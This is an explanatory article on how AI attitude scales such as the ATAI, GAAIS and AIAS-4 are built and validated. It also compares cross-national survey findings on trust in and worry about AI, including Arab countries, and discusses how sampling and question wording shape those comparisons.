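# Public attitudes toward AI across cultures, and whether attitude scales carry over to Arab and other non-Western populations

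## What does an AI attitude scale measure?

Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are people's lasting evaluations of the technology, from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable. Pollsters study them by asking large samples of the public a few questions, often in many countries at once. Psychologists more often give smaller samples an attitude scale, a questionnaire of several related statements. Polls generally find people in much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East more favourable to AI than people in North America and Europe. It is hard to tell from polls alone how much of that gap comes from differences in attitudes and how much from the way the questions were asked. Scales help somewhat, because researchers can use the answers to several statements to help judge whether the statements worked as intended.

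Psychologists usually say an attitude consists of thoughts, feelings and inclinations to act. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2024) describe this view in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*. For example, someone may believe that AI improves medical care, feel uneasy about it, and still choose a clinic that uses it. Researchers do not observe an attitude directly but infer it from responses, as Krägeloh (2025) stresses. Those responses also depend on the context in which people give them.

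### From answers to an attitude

Suppose a pollster asks how much people trust AI, and a respondent answers 7 out of 10. The 7 reflects the person's view of AI, but also what they take "trust" to mean, which product came to mind, and perhaps a habit of choosing high numbers. We can't separate these influences from a single answer. An attitude scale uses several statements, called items. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, the variation the items share plausibly reflects the attitude, and averaging the answers cancels out much of what is peculiar to each item. A habit of choosing high numbers doesn't cancel out, because it pushes every answer the same way. This is one reason many scales mix favourable and unfavourable statements.

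Polls still have one large advantage over AI attitude scales because they often draw representative samples, whereas psychologists have built and tested most of the scales on students or paid members of online panels.

For each item, statisticians write the idea as an equation:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + remainder

The factor is the unobserved attitude, which researchers infer from how answers to several items vary together. The loading is how strongly answers to the item vary with the factor. The intercept is the expected answer from a person at the factor's zero point, which researchers often set at one group's average. The remainder is the part of the answer specific to that item or that moment.

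Most standardised loadings fall between 0 and 1, and the square of a loading is the share of the variation in an item's answers that the factor accounts for. Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, tested their 20 items on 304 British adults. The item calling AI sinister had a loading of 0.85, so the factor accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in its answers. The item about AI systems making many errors had a loading of 0.31, so the factor accounted for about 10 per cent. They still kept this item because the scale would otherwise not have covered whether people can rely on the technology.

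Reliability is the consistency of the resulting score, and its usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For standardised items,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r their average correlation. Researchers usually hope for 0.70 or more, but length makes a great difference. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.38 have an alpha of 0.88, the value that Schepman and Rodway found for the favourable items of the GAAIS. Three items with exactly the same average correlation reach only 0.65, which is the value for the three fear items of a much shorter scale, the ATAI, in its first British sample. A low alpha on a short scale need not mean, then, that the items hang together badly. Nor does a high one prove that they measure a single thing, since two moderately related groups of items will also produce it if there are enough of them.

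To answer that question, researchers use confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure they specify in advance, for example that twelve items belong to one factor and eight to another. Software estimates the loadings, calculates the correlations between items that the structure implies, and compares these with the correlations in the data. Four indices summarize how closely the two sets of correlations match. The cut-offs below for the CFI, RMSEA and SRMR are those used by Gnambs and colleagues; researchers commonly apply the CFI cut-offs to the TLI as well.

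| Index | What it expresses | Good fit | Acceptable fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated | 0.97 or more | 0.95 or more |
| TLI (Tucker–Lewis index) | The same, with a penalty for complexity | 0.97 or more | 0.95 or more |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Misfit per degree of freedom | 0.05 or less | 0.08 or less |
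| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical gap between implied and observed correlations | 0.05 or less | 0.10 or less |

These cutoffs are conventions, and many papers use a looser one of 0.90 for the CFI and TLI. They are also unreliable for very short scales. A one-factor model with four items has only two degrees of freedom, so there are few ways the data could fail to fit it. Talik, Talik and Grassini report an excellent RMSEA of 0.029 for one such scale among 300 Americans, but its 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 0 (perfect fit) to 0.122 (poor fit).

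### The main scales and where they come from

Respondents to the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale, the ATAI, rate five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree):

- Acceptance: "I trust artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind."
- Fear: "I fear artificial intelligence" and two predictions, one that AI will destroy humankind and the other that it will cause many job losses.

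Its developers took these themes from a debate in the German media. They wrote the items in German, and bilingual researchers translated them into Chinese and English and back again. The first study included all three versions, but their wording differs slightly. The English has "benefit", while the German has *Bereicherung* ("enrichment") and the Chinese has a verb meaning "enrich". A translator who works from the English text is therefore not working from the original wording.

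The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) is much broader. In *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway turned hopes and worries from earlier surveys and studies into 32 statements, which they tested in May 2019 on 100 British workers. They kept 20, including "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people". The scoring can mislead newcomers because researchers reverse the negative items, so a high score on the negative half means few worries, whereas a high ATAI fear score means a lot of fear.

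In *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini (2023) aimed for a scale that was quicker than the GAAIS and less dramatic than the ATAI, which refers to AI destroying humankind. The draft had five items, one of which described AI as a threat to humans. Answers to that item correlated only weakly with the rest, so Grassini dropped it. The four remaining statements are all favourable: AI will improve my life, it will improve my work, I will use it in the future, and it is positive for humanity.

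The ATTARI-12 also gives one score but keeps both favourable and unfavourable statements. In *Attitudes Towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) wrote six of each and spread them evenly over thoughts ("AI will make this world a better place"), feelings ("I am afraid of AI") and behaviour ("I want to use technologies that rely on AI"). Chemnitz University of Technology lists Korean, Polish and Romanian translations by other teams on its *ATTARI* page but does not vouch for their quality.

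Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale does not measure favourable attitudes. *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses* lists its four parts as learning, job replacement, sociotechnical blindness (losing sight of the people and institutions behind a machine) and AI configuration, which concerns humanlike machines. Many papers shorten the scale's name to AIAS, so it is easily confused with Grassini's scale. *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, by researchers in Saudi Arabia and Oman, uses the same name and abbreviation for a separate questionnaire about using AI in academic writing.

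| Scale | Items and answers | Scores | Early samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAI | 5 items, 0–10 | Acceptance, fear | 461 people in Germany, 413 in China, 84 in the UK, mostly students |
| GAAIS | 20 items, 1–5 | Positive, negative | 100 UK workers, then 304 UK adults |
| AIAS-4 | 4 items, 1–10 | One | 230 UK adults, 300 US adults |
| ATTARI-12 | 12 items, 1–5 | One | 490 US online workers, 150 German students |
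| AI Anxiety Scale | 21 items, 1–7 | Four parts and a total | Chinese-speaking respondents |

The GAAIS and the AIAS-4 fit the description of Western scales exported to other populations reasonably well. The ATAI fits that description only in part, since it included Chinese respondents from the start and its English version is a translation. The AI Anxiety Scale began with Chinese speakers.

The labels are loose. "Western" covers both Poland and the United States, and "non-Western" covers most of humanity. "Arab" covers people from Morocco to Oman, in some of the world's richest and poorest countries, who share a written language but speak very different dialects at home. Samples are usually much narrower than their labels. About two thirds of the ATAI's first Chinese sample came from a research project at a technological university in Chengdu, and the British sample was 84 people recruited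 at one London college. Both are closer to student samples than to samples of the Chinese or British public.

### One attitude or two

Scale developers disagree about whether favourable and unfavourable views of AI are two separate attitudes or opposite ends of one. Combining them into a single score can hide the difference between mixed feelings and indifference. For example, on 0-to-10 scales, someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also to wreck the labour market might score 8 on both acceptance and fear, while someone with no strong views scores 5 on both. If the fear scores are reversed and averaged with the acceptance scores, both people get 5.

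Mixed feelings seem to be common. In the study of 304 British adults, scores on the positive and negative halves of the GAAIS, with the negative half reversed, had a correlation of only about 0.40. If acceptance and fear were opposite ends of one scale, the two scores would agree almost perfectly apart from measurement error. A two-factor model fitted well (CFI 0.987, TLI 0.986, RMSEA 0.032, SRMR 0.065), and a one-factor model did clearly worse on an index of how well a model should fit a new sample.

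Stein and colleagues doubt such splits, arguing that acceptance and fear "merely cover different poles of the same spectrum" (they attribute these two labels to the GAAIS, but the labels belong to the ATAI). But in their own data, a single factor fitted the ATTARI-12 poorly, and the fit became good only once they added another factor for the negatively worded items. They treat this added factor as a side effect of wording, and point out that the general factor still accounted for 79 per cent of the variation that the items shared. Krägeloh found much the same pattern but interpreted it differently. When 96 candidate statements, answered by 604 American adults, had to fit a single dimension, the negative ones were eliminated until only positive ones remained. The finished inventory has separate positive and negative halves, which Krägeloh treats as distinct attitudes.

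To test whether hopes and worries about AI are separate attitudes, it helps to check whether they relate differently to other measures. Correlations between items are not enough, because some people agree with most statements regardless of content. They score high on both hopes and worries, and enough of them can make one attitude look like two. Schepman and Rodway found that people who trust others in general saw more benefits in AI, while people who distrust corporations were less favourable on both halves of the scale. This suggests two attitudes, but not conclusively.

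Among 510 Polish adults, Talik and colleagues found that AIAS-4 scores correlated at 0.83 with the positive half of the GAAIS but at only 0.48 with the negative half. This suggests that the AIAS-4, which Grassini presents as a measure of general attitude, mostly measures acceptance. That is unsurprising, since the scale lost its only item about threat.

Separate scores for acceptance and fear are safer for comparing countries, because researchers can combine them later but can't recover them from a published total. Schepman and Rodway (2024), in *The measurement of attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, recommend two-part scales for capturing ambivalence, and they kept both parts when they cut the GAAIS to ten items, as they report in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026). *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards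 Artificial Intelligence Scale* notes that the developers advise against a single total, but the study of registered nurses describes one and cites a Chinese version with 15 of the items. Two papers that both report "GAAIS scores" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

### What it means for a scale to transfer

Researchers who write that a scale "transfers" to a new country may mean any of three things. One is that the items group together as they did in the original sample, so that the acceptance items still correlate with each other, and so do the fear items. This is the easiest claim to check, and if it fails, the scores have no clear meaning in the new sample.

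The scale should also predict what it is meant to predict. People with higher acceptance scores, for example, should be more willing to use AI products, as they were in the ATAI's first German and Chinese samples. A neat structure does not guarantee this, because items can correlate when they are worded alike, and the score may then have little to do with what people do.

The hardest claim to support is that averages are comparable, so that a mean of 6 in one country and 5 in another reflects a real difference in attitude. The items must have the same loadings and the same intercepts in both countries. Suppose a translator renders "trust" with a word that people normally keep for family and close friends. Everyone in that country might then answer the item one point lower than equally accepting people elsewhere. The problem would not show up in data from that country alone, because the items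 would still correlate and acceptance would still predict use. But ATAI acceptance is the average of two items, so the national mean would be half a point too low, and a reader would mistake the effect of the translator's word choice for a cultural difference.

The problem also occurs among Western countries. In AIAS-4 data from Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States, Talik and colleagues found the same single factor in all three countries but not the same intercepts, so the countries' average scores cannot be compared directly.

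## Where are people hopeful about AI, and where are they worried?

Most of the evidence on national differences comes from three large surveys by the polling company Ipsos, the Pew Research Center, and the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. All three show rich English-speaking countries among the most uneasy about AI. Their results differ more on where people are hopeful, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

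### What the surveys asked

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) presents the fifth yearly wave of the company's AI Monitor, from 32 countries. Respondents say whether they agree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". A separate statement covers excitement, so the same person can agree with both. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares countries in the previous wave. For that wave, Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025.

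Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and 5,023 Americans that June (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Respondents in both surveys heard a one-sentence description of AI and then said whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

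The Melbourne study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, is the largest and most detailed. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with at least 1,001 in each country. Their main measure combines seven questions about willingness to trust AI systems, rely on their output and share information with them. They also asked how optimistic, excited and worried people felt, each on a separate five-point scale.

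### Which countries come out where

In the 2026 Ipsos wave, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to be excited about AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks in it, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Across the 32 countries, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common. Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts nervousness in Britain at 62 per cent, against an average of 50, and excitement at 29 per cent, against an average of 51. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious English-speaking countries.

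China and Indonesia were at the other end of the 2025 wave, with the highest excitement and fewer than half of respondents nervous. Stanford HAI also reports that more than 80 per cent of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. That does not by itself show optimism, because people can dread a change they expect, but respondents in these countries were also more often excited than nervous.

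Willingness to trust AI in the Melbourne study ranged from 79 per cent in Nigeria to 25 per cent in Finland. India (76), Egypt (71) and China (68) followed Nigeria, and Japan (28) and the Czech Republic (31) were just above Finland. Romania, Colombia and Chile were in the middle, at 45 per cent. Using the International Monetary Fund's classification, Gillespie and colleagues found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones.

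Pew's ranking is rather different. The United States and Italy had the largest shares of people who were more concerned than excited, at 50 per cent each, followed by Australia (49), Brazil (48) and Greece (47). The Netherlands was exactly in the middle of the ranking at 34 per cent, and South Korea (16), India (19) and Israel (21) had the smallest shares. Israel also had the largest share of people who were mainly excited, at only 29 per cent. "Mainly excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

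The table compares 14 countries that both Pew and the Melbourne researchers surveyed. The first column of percentages comes from Gillespie and colleagues, and the other four come from Pew.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | More excited | Equally excited and concerned | More concerned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79 | 20 | 36 | 24 | 20 |
| India | 76 | 16 | 39 | 19 | 26 |
| South Africa | 62 | 18 | 42 | 30 | 10 |
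| Turkey | 56 | 19 | 35 | 26 | 20 |
| Brazil | 55 | 10 | 37 | 48 | 5 |
| Israel | 51 | 29 | 34 | 21 | 16 |
| Mexico | 51 | 13 | 47 | 35 | 6 |
| South Korea | 44 | 22 | 61 | 16 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 42 | 13 | 46 | 39 | 2 |
| United States | 41 | 10 | 38 | 50 | 1 |
| Sweden | 36 | 22 | 45 | 31 | 2 |
| Australia | 36 | 13 | 38 | 49 | 0 |
| Germany | 32 | 17 | 53 | 29 | 1 |
| Japan | 28 | 16 | 55 | 28 | 1 |

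The most consistent result is that people in rich English-speaking countries are uneasy about AI. In all four of these countries that Pew surveyed, the share of people who were mainly concerned was higher than in the median country (Canada, at 45 per cent, is not in the table). In the Melbourne study, Australia and New Zealand had the lowest acceptance of AI of all 47 countries. India and Nigeria were among the most favourable countries in both surveys, although a fifth or more of their respondents gave Pew no answer.

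Most of the evidence that Southeast Asians are hopeful about AI comes from Ipsos. The Melbourne study covered only one country in the region, Singapore, where half of respondents were willing to trust AI, a high share for an advanced economy but far below Nigeria's or India's. Pew surveyed only Indonesia, where 14 per cent of people were mainly excited and 32 per cent mainly concerned. The excited share is almost the same as in Britain, although Indonesia is one of the most excited countries in the Ipsos data. Ipsos surveys people online, whereas Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face and found that 43 per cent had heard nothing at all about AI.

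These results do not fit a simple contrast between the West and everyone else. In Pew's data, Brazilians are about as concerned as Americans, and Swedes and South Koreans tie as the most excited after Israelis. Germans are less likely to be mainly concerned than Indonesians, Mexicans or Argentines. The Melbourne data have different exceptions. Norway (54 per cent) and Spain (51) are well above South Korea and Japan in willingness to trust AI, while Sweden is in the bottom third. Brazil is ninth of 47, higher than its place in Pew's ranking suggests.

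Attitudes also differ a great deal within countries. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that 59 per cent of adults aged 50 and over in Greece were mainly concerned, compared with 18 per cent of those under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the one between the United States and South Korea. Among Greeks who were online almost constantly, 20 per cent were mainly concerned, compared with 52 per cent of other Greeks. In Britain, 47 per cent of women were mainly concerned, compared with 32 per cent of men. A national average can therefore depend heavily on whom a pollster reaches.

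### Hope varies more than worry

The Melbourne researchers asked about hope and worry separately, and hope differed much more than worry between emerging and advanced economies. In emerging economies, 82 per cent of people felt at least moderately optimistic about AI, compared with 61 per cent in advanced economies. For excitement, the figures were 74 and 51 per cent, and for worry, 56 and 64 per cent.

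Countries differ more in the benefits they expect from AI than in the risks they perceive. National averages for expected benefits ran from 2.8 out of 5 in Finland to 4.1 in Nigeria, while nearly every country's average for perceived risks was between 3.1 and 3.8. The exception is France, which averaged 4.0 in one of Gillespie and colleagues' tables but 3.5 in another that leaves out generative AI. Nigerians and Finns, who were at opposite ends on both trust and expected benefits, rated the risks similarly, at 3.2 and 3.4.

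In the ATAI's terms, this suggests that countries differ more in acceptance than in fear. It also helps to explain the results from Brazil, where people expected large benefits (3.9 out of 5) and over half were willing to trust AI, but 75 per cent were at least moderately worried. Colombians, Chileans, Mexicans and Argentines rated both the benefits and the risks higher than most other nationalities did. Latin America will look hopeful or anxious depending on whether a survey asks only about trust or only about worry.

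### How the question changes the answer

The form of the question can strongly affect the results, as it does in Britain. The share of Britons excited about AI products fell by 8 points to 29 per cent in the 2026 Ipsos wave, which implies about 37 per cent in spring 2025. In Pew's survey from the same spring, only 13 per cent were more excited than concerned. These figures are compatible, because many of the people who told Ipsos they were excited were presumably nervous as well, and Pew let people answer that they were equally excited and concerned, as 46 per cent of Britons did.

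Pew's question, like a single attitude score, cannot separate mixed feelings from indifference, since both can lead to the answer "equally". Ipsos uses separate statements for excitement and nervousness, which can tell the two apart, but only if it publishes how many people agreed with both. National percentages do not show this overlap. If 50 per cent of people are excited and 50 per cent are nervous, they could be the same people or two different halves of the population. Ipsos says that in many cases the same people are both excited and nervous.

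The two organisations also ask about different things. Ipsos asks about products and services, which people often choose for themselves. Pew asks about *increased* use in daily life, and someone happy with the AI they already have may still be uneasy about more of it. This may partly explain why Pew reports a median of 34 per cent mainly concerned and 16 per cent mainly excited, while Ipsos reports near parity.

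Gillespie and colleagues tested whether trust depends on the kind of AI by randomly assigning respondents to questions about one of four kinds. Healthcare AI was trusted most, with 52 per cent willing to trust it, compared with 45 per cent for AI in general and 42 per cent for AI that helps managers hire and promote people. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. The 10-point difference between healthcare AI and AI for hiring and promotion is more than half the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies.

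Survey results also depend on how researchers group the answers and whether they count people who gave none. The Melbourne study's headline figure of 72 per cent accepting AI includes the 39 per cent of respondents who accepted it only "moderately", while a third accepted it "highly" or "completely". If Pew excluded the 26 per cent of respondents in India who gave no answer, the share who were mainly excited would rise from 16 to 22 per cent, and the share who were mainly concerned from 19 to 26 per cent.

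The Japanese can seem fearful of AI, fairly relaxed or unmoved, depending on the survey. In the Melbourne study, Japan had the second-lowest trust in AI, and 70 per cent of respondents were at least moderately worried. Yet the same respondents rated the risks of AI at 3.1 out of 5, level with China and lower than every other country. In Pew's survey, only 28 per cent of Japanese adults were mainly concerned, well below the median. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that in the 2025 Ipsos wave, Japan was among the countries least likely to agree with statements about AI, whether they expressed excitement or nervousness.

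Small changes in wording can affect even how countries rank. Stanford HAI reports that 31 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81 per cent in Singapore and 76 per cent in Indonesia. When Pew asked about trust in "the United States" to regulate AI effectively, 44 per cent of Americans had at least some. In several other countries, fewer people trusted their own country to do so, with Greece lowest at 22 per cent. The two surveys covered different countries, but "government" may also have brought the current administration to mind more readily than the country's name did. *What does the public think about AI*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, describes survey results on AI as heavily dependent on framing, sampling and timing.

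### Has opinion changed?

The clearest evidence of change comes from 17 countries where the Melbourne researchers asked the same questions in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, the share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy had fallen from 63 to 56 per cent, and the share willing to rely on them from 52 to 43 per cent. The share who were worried had risen from 49 to 62 per cent. Each survey used a new sample, so the figures show changes in national opinion, not in individuals' views.

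Attitudes changed most in Brazil, where worry rose from 49 to 75 per cent and the share who thought that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks fell from 71 to 44. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI halved, from 43 to 21 per cent. Excitement fell from 58 to 35 per cent in France but rose from 57 to 75 in South Korea. Average worry fell in China and rose in the other 16 countries, though not always by much. Gillespie and colleagues found no clear difference in these trends between emerging and advanced economies. People in the more hopeful countries were becoming more cautious too.

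Ipsos data reported by Stanford HAI suggest a more positive trend. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. In the Melbourne study, however, belief that the benefits outweigh the risks fell in all three countries between 2022 and 2024, for example from 4.1 to 3.7 out of 7 in France. The different dates may explain some of this, and so may the subject, since the repeated Melbourne questions covered AI in general, healthcare and personnel decisions. People may have become more positive about products they use themselves but warier of systems others use to make decisions about them. Neither survey tests that explanation, so it is not yet safe to say that Germans or the French have become more or less favourable to AI.

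Asking about excitement and nervousness separately also shows changes that a single net score would hide. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest increase in any country Ipsos surveyed, but excitement also rose by 2 points. The worldwide averages have moved little. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* gives 52 per cent excited and 53 per cent nervous in 2025, against 51 and 50 per cent in 2026, and part of this small change may have occurred because countries were added. Ipsos thinks attitudes have shifted little since a jump between its 2022 and 2023 waves.

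The Pew and Melbourne data are well over a year old, and AI has advanced quickly since. Only the 2026 Ipsos wave is recent enough to reflect this year's developments.

### Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Pew surveyed no Arab countries, and Stanford HAI's comparison of excitement and nervousness in the 2025 Ipsos wave includes none. The best national figures on Arab opinion therefore come from the Melbourne study, which covered Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Gillespie and colleagues list all three among the six countries most consistently positive about AI, along with India, China and Nigeria. The table compares their results with those for the United Kingdom.

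| Measure | Egypt | Saudi Arabia | UAE | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI (%) | 71 | 62 | 65 | 42 |
| AI is trustworthy (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Acceptance of AI (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Expected benefits (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Perceived risks (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Benefits outweigh risks (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Current laws and safeguards are adequate (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

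Responses in the three Arab countries were similar on every measure and differed widely from Britain's on most. The exception was perceived risk, where the difference was only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The largest gap was over laws and safeguards, which people in the Arab countries considered fairly adequate and Britons did not. According to Middle East AI News' *Middle East workers embrace AI revolution*, 69 per cent of Egyptians, 66 per cent of Saudis and 73 per cent of people in the UAE also felt they had the skills and knowledge to use AI appropriately, compared with 36 per cent in the UK.

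These were online samples in which 74 to 82 per cent of the Arab respondents had university degrees, and other evidence from Egypt suggests that this matters. An undated Ipsos survey, *Spotlight Egypt*, found that only 36 per cent of Egyptians had heard of AI, 30 per cent saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and 25 per cent were excited about them. Awareness may well have risen since then, and trust and excitement are different, but it would still be rash to conclude from the Melbourne figure that seven in ten Egyptians trust AI.

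Egypt also has one of the region's few repeated survey questions. Middle East AI News reports that in a poll by the government's Information and Decision Support Center, 56 per cent of respondents thought greater reliance on AI would eliminate many jobs, almost the same as the 57 per cent in 2023. Nearly half (48.8 per cent) said AI could be a danger in the future, and 46.1 per cent of that group, or between a fifth and a quarter of all respondents, rated the danger at 8 or more out of 10. Yet 94 per cent of AI users in the poll rated AI's results as acceptable or excellent.

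More surveys cover the Gulf states, but few are good evidence about the whole population. In the UAE, KPMG (2025) reports that 53 per cent of respondents were confident that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, while 65 per cent were willing to rely on information from AI. Most people who live in the UAE are foreign nationals, many of them from South Asia, so a survey of its residents does not measure Arab opinion specifically. The sample was also 68 per cent male.

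Stanford HAI lists the UAE among six countries where over 60 per cent of people expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, whereas 67 per cent of Americans and 68 per cent of Canadians expected the reverse. The chart with this passage covers a different question, on innovation and regulation, so the figures need checking before use.

Saudi Arabia has looked enthusiastic about AI for several years. It came second only to China for positive feelings about AI products in Stanford's 2023 AI Index, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper. Telecom Review, a trade magazine, reports that a 2025 survey of 15,000 people in several countries gave the UAE a "comfort" score of 87 out of 100 and Saudi Arabia 86, just behind India and China at 88. But 82 per cent of respondents had knowingly used AI in the previous six months, so the scores mostly reflect the views of people who already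 use it. Research on Saudi citizens specifically is only beginning. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia*, AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 nationals from different regions, age groups and kinds of employment, and they call the result an early snapshot. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points.

The surveys behind a reported surge in Gulf optimism about AI cannot show how much opinion there changed. The Week's *Why GCC countries saw sharp rise in AI optimism in 2025* (2026) compares two surveys of employees by the accounting firm PwC, calls the change a dramatic flip and credits government strategy for much of it. In the 2023 survey, 39 per cent of respondents in the UAE and 41 per cent in Qatar and Saudi Arabia were optimistic that AI could improve their productivity. In 2025, about 80 per cent of employees across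 the Middle East said that it had done so. The earlier question was about expectations and the later one about experience, and the later figure covers the whole region rather than those three countries.

### The rest of the Arab world

Surveys that treat Arabs as a single public have produced very different results. In 2017 the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai and the job site Bayt.com surveyed 19,869 people online in 22 Arab countries. Khaleej Times, a newspaper in the UAE, reported that 59 per cent of internet users were concerned about AI applications, more than 70 per cent feared for privacy and 46 per cent expected job losses. The survey was done well before ChatGPT, and the questions were about concerns, but the answers still suggest that Arab publics have not always been enthusiastic about AI.

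A more recent paper gives a much more positive picture. *Developing and Validating the Arabic Version* (Barajeeh, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2025) introduced Arabic versions of the AT-GLLM and AT-PLLM, the two scales that adapt the ATAI to large language models. It reports that 77 per cent of respondents in ten Arab countries were familiar with AI and that eight in ten viewed AI products and services positively, attributing these figures to a 2024 paper by Syed and colleagues. It cites the same paper for a figure on "the Saudi public", 24.7 per cent of whom feared losing jobs to AI, alongside another about creative workers in the UAE. A separate ten-country study in its references, by Al Omari and colleagues, sampled nursing students. None of this establishes what the general public thinks in ten countries, so quoting the 77 and 80 per cent figures as general public opinion would be misleading.

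The Al Habtoor Research Centre published a poll in November 2025 on whether Arab societies depend on foreign AI models and how this affects their values and identity. No participant answered that Arab societies don't depend on these models at all. In a large and varied sample, every option usually gets at least a few responses, so the poll may have reached a fairly narrow group. The subject is still worth pursuing because the large international surveys hardly touch on it. Someone may trust AI to give useful answers and still resent relying on foreign companies for it.

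There is hardly any national evidence for the Levant and most of North Africa. Neither Pew nor the Melbourne researchers surveyed Jordan, Lebanon, Syria, Iraq, the Palestinian territories, Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Mauritania or Sudan. They also did not survey Yemen or the Gulf states of Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman and Qatar, although PwC has surveyed Qatari employees. Results from Egypt cannot stand in for Morocco or Lebanon, and results from the Gulf monarchies are a poor guide to either country because the monarchies have high incomes and ambitious state AI programmes.

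Researchers can survey most of these countries properly. The Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies (2026), based in Doha, interviewed more than 40,000 people in 15 Arab countries between October 2024 and August 2025 for its Arab Opinion Index, including the first such poll inside Syria. The center's *About AOI 2025* lists countries in the Maghreb, the Nile Valley, the Levant and the Gulf, though not the UAE. The interviewers asked about social media, digital trust and misinformation, but the published summary contains no results on AI. Researchers would learn more about Arab opinion from two or three questions on AI in the next round than from another online poll in the Gulf.

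## Could survey methods produce the differences between countries?

An online poll in Egypt and a telephone poll in Sweden can give different results even if Egyptians and Swedes feel the same about AI. The pollsters may reach different kinds of people or treat those without an opinion differently. Respondents may also use the answer scale differently, or judge themselves against the people around them, who differ between the two countries.

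Such effects don't have to be large to matter. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, examined answers from 29 countries about driverless cars, robotic surgery and AI taking jobs. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation. A typical country's average therefore differs from the international average by roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of answers within a country. A method effect of that size could move a middling country into the hopeful group.

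### Who answers

Ipsos and the Melbourne researchers surveyed people online. This matters little where nearly everyone uses the internet, but it misses many people elsewhere. In the notes to its multi-country online polls, Ipsos has long cautioned that its samples in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey, among others, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Most of these countries are in the regions where its respondents appear hopeful about AI.

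Ideally, researchers would ask the same question online and face to face in one country. The nearest case so far is Indonesia, which looked excited in Ipsos' online data and rather worried in Pew's face-to-face interviews, but the questions differed too. Simple arithmetic gives a better idea of the size of the problem:

error = excess share of a group in the sample × difference between that group's opinion and other people's

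In Israel, Poushter and colleagues found that 46 per cent of adults under 35 were mainly excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 50 and over. A sample in which the younger group's share was 10 percentage points too high and the older group's 10 points too low would overstate excitement by about 3 points.

The error could be much larger in Egypt. Gillespie and colleagues used what they call representative research panels, yet about three quarters or more of their respondents in each Arab country had degrees. Suppose that graduates were 80 per cent of the Egyptian sample but only 20 per cent of Egyptian adults, and that they were 20 points more willing to trust AI than other people. The national figure would then fall from 71 to 59 per cent, still well above Britain's 42. To eliminate the difference between Egypt and Britain, graduates would have to be about 48 points more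 trusting than other Egyptians, a much wider gap than the 31 points between younger and older Israelis.

Pew avoids most of this problem because it doesn't rely on people who volunteer for online panels, but its mix of interview methods creates another. Its contractors interviewed people in person in Israel, Turkey, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina, and by telephone in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries. Apart from Israel, all the countries with in-person interviews are middle-income, and all those surveyed by telephone are rich. If people are more polite about new technology when they talk to an interviewer in person, the result will look like a difference between poorer and richer countries.

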